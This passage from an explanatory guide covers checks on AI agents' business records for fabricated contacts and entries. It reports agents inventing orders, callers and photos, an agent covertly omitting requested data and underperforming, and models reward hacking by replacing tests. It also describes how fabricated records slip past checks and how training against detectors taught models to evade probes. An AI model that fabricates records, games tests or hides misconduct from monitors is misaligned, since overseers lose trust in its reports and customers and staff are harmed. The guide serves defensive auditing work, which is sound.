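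Later agents have also invented dealings with outsiders. In April 2026 NBC News reported that Luna, an agent that runs a shop in San Francisco, had told the broadcaster about a tea order it never placed. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also mentions false statements about signing a lease. Luna listed tea among the shop's products in an interview with Sherwood News, but tea on the shelf would not prove that Luna had ordered it. The supplier's order book could show whether it had.

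In September 2026, Business Insider reported that an agent had insisted a user sent it a photo that did not exist. A reviewer can check such a claim in the message history, where a real photo would appear as an attachment.

Asking the agent for its source can help if someone checks the answer. Investor.bg's *Изкуственият интелект става все по-умен, а да хванеш грешките му*, which retells a Wall Street Journal article, describes a Minneapolis man whose Gemini assistant reported emails from two women he did not know, one wanting rum and whisky and the other chocolate bars. When he asked which account the emails came from, Gemini gave an address that was not his. He suspected a data leak until Google investigated and found that the account was inactive and the senders did not exist.

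### Did any contact occur?

To verify a note, a company can check that some contact took place, then who took part, and finally whether the note matches what they said. A program can do the first check on every note by looking for the contact in records the agent did not write.

| Contact | Where to look | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Mail server's log | Whether anyone read it |
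| Phone call | Carrier's or phone system's call record | Who spoke and what they said |
| Text message | Provider's delivery record | Who was holding the phone |
| Video meeting | Meeting software's attendance log | Whether the names are real |
| Planned meeting | Customer's acceptance of the invitation | Whether the meeting went ahead |

Email software normally gives each message a unique identifier. The agent should put this identifier in its note, and the program should look it up and compare the message's sender, recipient and time with the note. An agent can make up an identifier that looks right, so checking only the format is not enough. The execution log can confirm that the agent sent an email, but it won't show a call that a clerk answered.

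A call record usually gives both phone numbers, the start time and the duration. The duration helps in checking the agent's account of the call. For example, a 12-second call is too short to agree on a price, a delivery date and a return, and it may have reached voicemail. A calendar entry is weaker evidence because it shows at most that someone planned a meeting, and the agent may have created the entry itself.

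Suppose the wholesaler compares its 2,000 monthly contact notes with its phone and mail records. Nine of the ten invented contacts have no match, and the tenth happens to match a genuine call from the same garage. If 3% of the genuine contacts also lack a match, for instance because a clerk used a personal phone, the program lists about 69 notes, 13% of them invented. As with entries in an execution log, each call record should support only one note.

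### Who took part?

A call from the garage's number shows that someone there phoned, but not that it was Dana. A program can compare the name, number and email address in the note with the customer file and the staff list. This check would have caught the invented Sarah at once. An unknown name doesn't prove that the agent invented the caller, though, because the caller may be new or the agent may have misspelled the name.

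The agent must not control the contact list used to check its records. For the second phase of the shop experiment described in *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic gave the agent software for tracking customers and suppliers. Such software lets an agent look up real names, but if the agent can add contacts without approval, it can add an invented person and later find that person in the list.

Agents can also record the wrong person in a conversation that did take place. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial AI scribes, programs that listen to medical consultations and write the notes. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe called the patient Gemzar, a brand of chemotherapy drug. The same scribe described a 32-year-old woman when the patient had introduced himself as John Smith. The scribes had no patient records to consult, so such errors may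 be rarer in clinics that supply those records. A business can make guessing less likely by letting the agent enter "caller unknown".

### Does the note match the conversation?

The last step requires a recording, or a transcript made by software the agent doesn't control. If the agent wrote the transcript, it could have invented one that supports every claim in the note.

*FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check summaries of calls to contact centres. The reviewer first splits each claim into its smallest parts. "The customer was annoyed about slow delivery" becomes four claims: there was a delivery, it was slow, the customer was annoyed, and the slow delivery was the reason. The reviewer looks for an explicit mention of concrete things, such as the delivery, but accepts implied evidence for descriptions and feelings. The reviewer also checks the link between the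 parts separately. If any part lacks support, the whole claim fails.

These instructions raised agreement between two human reviewers from a kappa of 0.28 to 0.58. Kappa reached 0.82 only after the researchers removed claims that people could reasonably judge either way, most of which were about feelings or causes. A company should therefore let reviewers answer "unclear".

### A call note with five claims

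A clerk at the wholesaler takes a call, and the agent writes this note: "Dana from the garage called. Dana accepted delivery on Thursday, but two of the 40 discs arrived cracked. Dana wants replacements, not a refund, and was angry about the delay. We asked Dana to keep the cracked discs for collection."

The carrier's record shows a call from the garage's number that lasted three minutes and 40 seconds, so someone at the garage did make contact. The number and Dana's name are both in the customer file. In the recording, however, the caller introduces himself as Luis and says he needs to ask Dana about the delivery, which shows that Dana was not on the call.

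The clerk then checks the five claims, reading "Dana" as "the caller":

| Claim | What the recording contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two discs arrived cracked | Luis reports two cracked discs | Supported |
| The caller wants replacements, not a refund | Luis asks for two more discs and turns down a refund | Supported |
| The caller accepted delivery on Thursday | Luis thinks Thursday might work but has to ask Dana | Unsupported |
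| The clerk asked the caller to keep the cracked discs | Nobody mentions this | Unsupported |
| The caller was angry about the delay | Luis mentions that a car has been waiting since Monday | Unclear |

Without the recording, the whole note would have passed. The agent overstated what was said in the call when it turned a possible Thursday delivery into a firm one, and it had no basis for the request to keep the discs. The wholesaler should correct the name, mark Thursday as provisional and phone the garage about the cracked discs before someone throws them away.

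Fox and colleagues found both problems in medical notes. One note recorded a heart test as done although the clinician still had to arrange it. Another recorded that the clinician had explained the risks of aspirin, when the clinician had only asked whether an earlier doctor had explained them.

### How often AI-written notes contain inventions

Most of the measurements come from medicine. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report on a 2024 pilot in which physicians at the University of California, Davis, reviewed 356 draft notes from their own visits. The physicians found made-up information in 41 notes (11.5%) and rated the possible harm as serious in nine of them. They usually reviewed a note within hours, but they relied on their own knowledge of the visit, so they may have missed some inventions. Of the pilot's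 960 notes with data on editing, physicians left 143 completely unchanged, so a company can't assume that people will correct every draft.

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations, most of them acted or scripted, through the three scribes and checked the resulting 565 notes against transcripts. Two AI models tried to refute each suspected error, and a third settled disagreements. In 31.3% of the notes, at least one error was not refuted. This figure includes omissions and distorted facts as well as inventions, and it falls to 24.8% without invented identities and dates, which a patient record might have prevented. In ten remote consultations, scribes wrote up physical examinations that could not have taken place. During one phone call, the clinician mentioned being unable to examine the patient, but the note described an examination of the rash.

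The error rate depended heavily on the reviewers' instructions. The researchers took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 suspected errors, and compared four ways of reviewing them:

| Review | Suspected errors confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter model, told to refute where possible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| More lenient model, same instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
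| Stricter model, told to keep anything worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The number of records flagged as fabricated also depends on whether reasonable inferences count as fabrications. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that reasonable medical inferences are not fabrications, although many studies count them as such. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe vendor in which accepting such inferences lowered the share of flagged notes from 35.2% to 9.1%. A business must likewise decide whether to flag a record when an agent writes that a customer who ordered winter tyres is "preparing for winter".

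Studies also count different things. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports wrong content in 36 of 2,160 data points (1.7%) for a scribe that also used video. This can be compatible with an error in almost a third of notes, because each note contains many statements. If each statement had a 2% chance of being wrong, a note with 20 statements would have a 33% chance of containing at least one error. In a trial described in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of surveyed staff reported hallucinations, but this is a share of staff, not of notes.

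There are fewer results from business calls. In Shin and colleagues' contact-centre test, 65 of 410 AI-written claims (16%) lacked support. The published conversations were synthetic, but the researchers had seen a similar share in real ones. When one model was asked why a customer had called, its answer was that the call was about "the management system", although the recording contained only a voicemail.

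Good source data helps prevent fabrication. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) found no invented clinical content in 135 letters to insurers, for which the model had received each patient's details in structured form. The wholesaler could similarly give its agent the order number, the caller's number and the time of the call instead of letting it fill them in.

None of these figures measures how often agents invent entire interactions, because in every study the model had a real or simulated conversation, or a set of case details, to write about.

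### How well automatic checks find them

The best model in the test by Shin and colleagues, OpenAI's o1, reached an F1 of 0.86 at finding unsupported claims. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If precision and recall were both 0.86, the model would find 56 of the 65 unsupported claims and wrongly flag nine supported ones. Small models did much worse, and GPT-4.1-nano scored between 0.29 and 0.50 depending on the prompt. All the models in this test date from 2025 or earlier.

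*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of a model judge on pairs of medical notes that differed by one error. When the error was something added or altered, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs. When it was an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. This matters for call notes because an omission can make a true statement misleading, as when a note says that a customer ordered 40 discs but leaves out that the customer cancelled them a minute later. Listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note worked better, but the best version still found only 36.9% of notes with omissions, at a false positive rate of 6.2%.

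A company usually has one note to judge and no correct version to compare it with. In a test on medical texts labelled by physicians, one judge caught 51.3% of the texts that contained errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones. It had no source document to check against, so a judge with a transcript might do better. Suppose 230 of the wholesaler's 2,000 notes contained an invented detail, the same share as in the Davis pilot. At those rates, the judge would flag 118 of them along with 177 correct notes, so 40% of the flagged notes would contain an invented detail.

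The most recent results on real business calls come from *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026), a study from the phone company Dialpad. The researchers asked 22 models whether staff had carried out particular steps during a call, such as verifying the caller's identity. The best model answered 87.5% of these yes-or-no questions correctly. If its mistakes were independent, it would judge all five claims in a five-claim note correctly only about half the time. When the models had to choose a call's outcome from a list of 30, none got more than 55.2% right.

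Nine of the models were decision models, which choose from a list of permitted answers and give a probability for each. When a customer's request matched none of the listed purposes, eight of the nine detected this in only 6% to 27% of cases, while Gemini-Decision-1 did so in 87%. A company that uses such a model to fill in the reason for each call should therefore test it on wrong numbers and voicemails.

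The probabilities a decision model gives its answers can help determine which notes a person should check. One such model, JEV, identified the customer's purpose correctly in 79% of all cases and in 97% of those where it gave its answer a probability of at least 90%. However, 12 of its 14 confident mistakes involved requests that matched none of the listed purposes.

Checking a note against its source can still confirm a false note if the source is wrong. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated consultations in which interpreters made 20 errors. One AI scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes, and another repeated 12. A transcription program that writes "fifty" when a customer says "fifteen" has the same effect, so a clerk should listen to the recording when an amount matters.

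### Why detectors of AI-written text do not help

The wholesaler's agent writes every note as part of its job, so a detector of machine-written text cannot tell notes about real calls from notes about invented ones. Its precision would be about 0.5%, the same as picking notes at random.

When a log quotes an email that a customer supposedly wrote, looking up the email on the mail server is simpler than running an AI-text detector on it and gives a much clearer answer. Customers also use AI to write emails, and a short message contains little text for a detector to analyze.

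### Contacts without a recording

Many genuine contacts leave no recording, such as a chat at the counter or a call to a clerk's own phone. The wholesaler should not delete notes of these contacts just because it cannot verify them. It can mark each note as confirmed, unconfirmed or contradicted, and require confirmation before anyone uses an unconfirmed note to change a price, a credit limit or a delivery.

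Other events may indirectly support the record. If Dana supposedly asked at the counter for an extra box of brake pads and the garage later paid for it, the conversation becomes more believable, though the payment doesn't show what else they discussed. For conversations at the counter, the clerk who was there can confirm the note, preferably on the same day.

If other checks can't confirm that a conversation took place, someone can call the customer. The caller should use a number that was on file before the agent wrote the note, because the agent may have invented any number in the note. An open question such as "What did we agree about delivery?" is better than "You agreed to Thursday, didn't you?", since a busy customer may just say yes to the second. The agent under suspicion should not make the call or write up the answer.

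Calling customers about all 69 unmatched notes would take almost six hours a month at five minutes each. Some customers won't answer, and others will have forgotten a short call, so "I don't remember" should leave the note unconfirmed. The wholesaler could also email customers a summary after every call and ask them to correct it. This catches some errors with little effort, but silence is weak evidence of agreement, as with an auditor's negative confirmation.

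### The privacy cost of keeping audio

Recording every call would make verification easier, and storage is cheap. A minute of telephone-quality audio takes up about half a megabyte, so 2,000 four-minute calls a month would need around 4 gigabytes. Privacy is the bigger problem. Recordings can contain card numbers, health problems and remarks about people who never agreed to the recording, and anyone who steals them gets this information in the speaker's own voice.

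The law also limits what companies can record and keep. California and some other US states require everyone on a confidential call to consent to its recording. EU data protection law requires a legal basis for keeping personal data and forbids companies from keeping it in identifiable form longer than they need it. Customers may also object to the use of records other than recordings. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise* reports that testers raised privacy concerns about an assistant with access to users' email, messages, calendars, audio, location and screens. A company would use several of the same records to verify a contact.

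One compromise is to check notes soon after each call and delete most recordings after about 30 days, keeping only those behind disputed or important claims. But some fabrications surface later. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip its agent had sent to the Philadelphia police, so a 30-day policy would have erased any audio by then. Keeping transcripts for longer exposes less than keeping recordings, but nobody can correct a transcription error once the audio is gone. Call records without audio reveal even less, and they are enough to show that a call took place.

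## How fabricated records pass checks, and what automated checks cannot show

A fabricated record passes a check if the information the check uses would look the same for a genuine record. This can happen without any plan to deceive. Each kind of check can miss fabrications this way, and a company can catch them only with a check that uses different information.

### Four ways past a check

| How the record passes | Checks that fail | Checks that still work |
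|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote both of the records that the company compares | Matching the agent's order, delivery note and invoice | Execution log, mail server, carrier and bank records |
| The agent revised the entry until a known check accepted it | Fixed rules, format checks | Log of rejected versions, random samples, outside records |
| The entry resembles genuine ones | Anomaly detectors, digit tests, reading the entry | Execution log, bank matching, stock counts, asking the customer |
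| The log faithfully preserves a false input | Receipts, hash chains, grounding checks | The same figure from an independent source |

When one agent writes an order, a delivery note and an invoice, their agreement shows only that the agent was consistent. The wholesaler can find this weakness before anything goes wrong by listing who can edit each record that a check compares. If the agent can edit both records in a comparison, removing its permission to edit one of them will probably help more than buying a better detector.

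Even a good check is less effective when an agent can submit a new version after each rejection. If a check rejects 90% of invented entries and each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With 22 versions, it is 90%. In practice, the versions are not independent, and an error message that identifies the problem makes the next version more likely to pass.

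The wholesaler should still keep its error messages, because clear errors made agents more honest about failed tools, but it can limit the number of resubmissions. The Carnegie Mellon Monitor allowed one, which in this example would let 19% of invented entries through. The wholesaler should also log every rejected version. If a purchase order number changed three times before the software accepted it, someone should ask the garage for the real one.

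A false input is harder to notice because every later step handles it correctly. In Basu's test of signed receipts, 98.7% of the claims in the highest trust category were correct. Most of the remaining 1.3% were wrong because the tool had returned wrong data. Those tools were simulated, so the error rate of real banking or stock software could be quite different. Truncated data also passes checks, since the log accurately records the incomplete result. A second source helps only if it is independent, and two screens that read the same database are not independent.

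### The limit for a detector that sees only the record

If fabricated and genuine records look nearly the same, no detector can separate them well from the records alone. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) applied this argument to detectors of machine-written text, but the mathematics holds for any two kinds of data.

The limit depends on the total variation distance, which measures how different the two kinds of records are. Take any group of possible records, such as all sales with a round quantity. Work out the probability that a fabricated record falls into the group, and the probability that a genuine one does. The distance D is the largest difference that any group can produce, as *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines it:

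D = maximum over all groups E of |P(fabricated record in E) − P(genuine record in E)|

A distance of 0 means that the two kinds of records follow exactly the same pattern, and 1 means that they never overlap.

The limit follows in three steps:

1. A detector divides all possible records into those it flags and those it does not. Call the flagged group F.
2. Recall is the probability that a fabricated record falls into F, and the false positive rate is the probability that a genuine one does.
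3. F is one of the groups in the definition, so the difference between these probabilities cannot exceed D.

Therefore:

recall ≤ false positive rate + D

Recall also cannot exceed 100%. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) derives the same limit from Le Cam's lemma, a standard result in statistics.

Suppose the distance is 0.1 and the wholesaler accepts a false positive rate of 1%. Recall is then at most 11%. The detector would flag, on average, at most about two of the 20 invented ledger entries in a month, along with about 100 genuine ones. A recall of 90% at the same false positive rate would require a distance of at least 0.89.

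The best possible detector may find less than 11% of invented sales. Suppose that 40% of invented sales and 30% of genuine ones have a quantity divisible by ten, and that they are otherwise alike. The distance is again 0.1. To keep false positives at 1%, the detector can flag only one in 30 of the sales with round quantities, so it finds 1.3% of the invented sales. It would find 11% if the difference were concentrated in a rare feature, for example if 11% of invented sales and 1% of genuine ones named the same contact.

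Adding more detectors of the same kind does not raise the limit. If ten programs check the same entry and vote on it, the result still depends only on what that entry contains.

Nobody knows the distance D for a real ledger, but test results give a minimum, because D is at least a detector's recall minus its false positive rate. On the garden tool ledger, the isolation forest flagged 97% of the planted anomalies and 11% of the normal entries, so D was at least 0.86. But the researchers had planted entries that were meant to be unusual. An agent that fills a gap with a typical customer, product and price could produce entries much closer to genuine ones. In the experiments for *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, the estimated distance between human and machine text shrank as models became more advanced.

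### Pooling records and adding a second source

Chakraborty and colleagues argue that the limit matters less when a detector can examine many records from one source. Small differences add up across records, so the distance between two batches approaches 1 as the batches grow, even if single records are hard to tell apart.

In the round-quantity example, a batch of 400 genuine sales would contain about 120 round quantities, and a batch of 400 invented sales about 160. If the wholesaler flags every batch with at least 142, it will wrongly flag about 1% of genuine batches and catch about 97% of invented ones. Checking sales one at a time, with the same false positive rate, would catch at most 1.3% of invented sales.

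The number of records needed grows roughly with 1/D², so halving the distance D means collecting four times as many. Even more are needed if the records depend on each other, for example because an agent copies details from its previous entry. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two passages from the same source instead of one. The text came from models now several years old.

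Pooling works when a batch is wholly genuine or wholly invented, such as the 4,000 users that Replit's agent generated. It does little to detect 20 invented entries scattered among 10,000, because they are too few to shift the totals noticeably, as in the Benford example. Pooling also cannot show which entries in a suspicious batch are false.

A counterparty record changes the result for single entries because the detector can examine a pair of records. When the wholesaler checked its contact notes against phone and mail records, nine of the ten invented contacts had no match, compared with 3% of the genuine ones. The distance between genuine and invented pairs is therefore at least 0.87, however natural the notes sound. This advantage disappears if the agent can also write the second record, or if genuine events usually leave no trace in it.

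### Whether training against a detector teaches concealment

A developer could use a detector of false statements during training and reward the model when the detector finds nothing. The model might become more honest, or it might learn to make false statements that the detector misses. In the second case, a company that later ran a similar detector on its agent's records would have little protection.

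*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports both outcomes. The experiments used 65,000 examples in which an assistant could answer truthfully or contradict information it had received. A detector that read the model's activations helped label the answers. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1.

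When the model generated its own answers during training and learned which ones scored well, its honesty depended heavily on the detector's recall. With recall below about 70%, the trained model lied in more than 85% of its answers, and the detector missed nearly all of these lies. With high recall, the model became mostly honest. A strong penalty for moving away from the original, honest model also prevented lying at a recall of about 70%. Training only on fixed pairs of answers kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic levels of recall.

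With those rewards, if the detector missed lies at random, lying would be advantageous on average only at a recall below one third. The model became deceptive at a much higher recall, presumably because it learned which kinds of lies the detector missed.

Newer evidence supports this explanation. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on tasks where it could cheat. In a programming task, it could replace the tests meant to check its code. Penalties from a probe or a model judge did not stop the cheating in most of the ten runs. Simulated monitors that were right only 70% or 90% of the time did as well or better, because their errors were random and gave the model no pattern to exploit. With the 90% monitor, cheating earned an expected reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25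 for an honest attempt.

The model first exploited mistakes the probe had made from the start, and later its activations changed in ways that lowered the probe's scores. A probe trained on examples from three earlier runs prevented cheating when the researchers repeated those runs. The probe also suppressed cheating in new runs, but the model's activations shifted away from what it could detect. A model can therefore partly learn to evade a probe before anyone sees it misbehave.

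In another task, which was close to record-keeping, the model wrote short biographies and earned rewards for the number of facts, their accuracy and the quality of the text, so it learned to add invented facts. With more carefully designed monitors, Wong and colleagues brought cheating on this task and a medical one back to the level before training in some cases.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about training with detectors. At the interpretability company Goodfire, they used probes to find claims that Gemma-3-12B might have invented. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each claim, and other probes scored its response. The trained model made up 58% fewer claims when it ran with the probes.

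Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model inventing less. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it, and 13 from the corrections fixing errors. A company that used the trained model without the probes would presumably lose most of the benefit.

During training, the reward probes used activations from a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could not raise its score by changing its own activations. Cundy and Gleave's detector also used the original model's activations, but their model still learned to word its lies so that the detector missed them. Using a frozen model therefore seems to prevent evasion through changed activations but not through changed wording.

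Training against a weak detector can teach a model concealment, but training against a detector with high recall, with strong limits on how far the model may change, can make it more honest. None of the three studies trained a model with more than 12 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how high the recall and how strong the limits must be for the much larger models that businesses use. Cundy and Gleave recommend a recall above 90% and monitoring that plays no part in training. The wholesaler could follow the second recommendation even though it trains no models. If it picks the prompts or models that get the fewest flags, it also selects for entries that escape those flags, so it should leave at least one check out of that choice.

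Developers can also apply such pressure by accident. OpenAI discovered that the models scoring answers during training had sometimes seen the trained model's written reasoning, which might have taught it to leave out incriminating thoughts. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI that serious damage is unlikely. But the reviewer notes that OpenAI's tests could have missed a rare effect, such as a model learning not to mention a worrying goal that it used to mention in 0.1% of the affected runs. The reviewer estimated a chance of about 3% that the models had learned to suppress such remarks. Invented entries in a ledger may be just as rare, so a good average score for an agent's written reasoning is weak evidence that the reasoning would reveal them.

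### Events with no second witness

Some genuine events leave no record except the agent's entry, such as a small cash payment or a discount that a clerk and a garage owner agree on at the counter. An invented event of the same kind would leave the same evidence, so no later check can distinguish the two unless someone remembers what happened.

The company can create a second, independent record when an event happens. The wholesaler could have the till text every cash customer a receipt, or require the clerk to confirm a discount in a system the agent cannot edit. These measures cannot confirm old entries, so the wholesaler has to leave those marked as unconfirmed or decide that they are too small to matter.

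### Estimates and judgements

Suppose customers owe the wholesaler $200,000, and its agent estimates that 2% will go unpaid. The agent posts a $4,000 allowance for bad debts. A program can confirm the balance and the multiplication, but no record contains the correct percentage, because the customers have not yet paid or defaulted.

Waiting to see how much goes unpaid does not fully settle whether the agent fabricated the estimate. If $9,000 turns out to be uncollectable, the estimate was too low, but a careful accountant might have made the same one. An accurate estimate could also have been a guess. The company can, however, check the execution log to see whether the agent had any basis for the number. If the agent never opened the payment history and nobody supplied a percentage, the 2% is fabricated even if it proves right.

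Over time, the wholesaler can compare many estimates with what happened. If the allowance was too low in 11 of 12 months, something is wrong with the method. The wholesaler can check judgements such as "customer unlikely to reorder" in the same way, but a description of someone's mood may never have an outcome to compare it with.

### Omitted records

Any check that starts from a log entry misses events that were never logged. Even with no false positives and 100% recall on the existing records, it would miss a complaint that the agent never wrote down.

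To find omissions, the company has to start from an outside record and look for the matching entry in its own log. If the phone carrier lists 1,300 calls with customers and the customer file has notes on 1,260, 40 calls lack a note. The carrier's list does not show whether those calls were wrong numbers or complaints. If no outside list exists, the company cannot estimate how many events are missing.

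Within a session, a program can list the receipts that the agent never cited, but the list will be long and most of the omissions harmless, because even honest reports leave out most actions. OpenAI's November 2026 report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* describes GPT-6 Astra leaving requested data out of an export and choosing not to mention it, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the model's underperformance, thezvi reported.

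### Intent

A log can show that an agent had the correct figure and wrote a different one. This rules out missing data as the cause, but the agent might still have misread the figure or followed a bad instruction.

The experiments on training also suggest that a model can conceal things without planning to. It can drift towards wording that a detector misses because such answers earned more reward. Andon Labs found that in nearly all the apparent deception by its vending machine agents, the agent invented something to please a customer. This could be deliberate lying or a habit the model picked up in training.

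A company can usually learn more by looking for the cause of a fabrication than for the agent's motive. The wholesaler could rerun the task in a test copy of its systems and change one condition at a time. If the agent stops inventing order numbers once the form accepts "unknown", the required field was at least part of the cause, and the wholesaler can fix it without knowing what the agent intended.

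### What human review costs

Andon Labs could read almost every customer conversation while it ran only seven vending machines. It could not keep reading everything by hand once it also reviewed messages between agents, reasoning and tool calls.

Checking all 10,000 of the wholesaler's monthly ledger entries at five minutes each would take 833 hours, which is full-time work for about five people, and would cost about $33,300 at $40 an hour. Checking only the 218 entries that the detector flagged in the earlier base-rate example would cost about $730.

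| | Flagged entries only | All entries |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a month | 18 | 833 |
| Cost | about $730 | about $33,300 |
| Invented entries found | 18 | 20 |
| Cost per invented entry found | about $40 | about $1,670 |

Finding the last two invented entries would therefore cost about $16,300 each, far more than most brake disc orders are worth. The wholesaler could review flagged entries every week, because uncorrected errors can build up, as they did over the months in Penrose's bookkeeping test.

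The table also assumes that the clerks recognise every invented entry, but they will not do this by reading alone. If they did only as well as the people who read altered agent records without an independent log, they would find about seven of the 20 invented entries and question nearly 1,000 genuine ones.

Reviewing an action beforehand makes sense when it is rare and hard to undo. At Andon Labs, a customer pretending to have a $1 million budget persuaded an agent to draft an email to MIT about licensing algorithms, but the email failed human review and was never sent. The wholesaler could require approval for large refunds, new suppliers and changes to bank details while letting routine orders through.

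### False accusations

A flag is a reason to look at an entry, but people may take it as proof that somebody lied. If the wholesaler in the base-rate example phoned the customer behind every flagged sale to demand proof of the order, it would bother about 11 honest customers for every invented entry it found. In Basu's test, 23% of the claims the system rated unreliable were correct.

Customers can also suffer when the entry really is false. If the agent invents the $1,400 sale, the garage will receive reminders for discs it never ordered, and its denial may sound like an excuse. The wholesaler might then stop deliveries to the garage or report a bad debt. The wholesaler should suspend reminders as soon as a customer disputes an invoice, and look for the original order on the mail server before asking the customer for anything.

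Staff face a more serious risk, because invented records can look like theft. If the agent posts a payment that never arrived, the ledger shows $1,400 that is not in the bank, and suspicion falls on whoever handles payments. If it invents a purchase of 40 discs, the shelf holds 40 fewer than the records show, and warehouse staff come under suspicion. Conversely, an employee who stole discs could blame the agent.

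The execution log is the best place to start in both cases, because it shows whether the agent posted the entry and what data it had at the time. Until someone has checked the log and the bank or delivery records, the wholesaler should describe the entry as unconfirmed and avoid naming a culprit. The employee should also see the evidence and have a chance to explain it.
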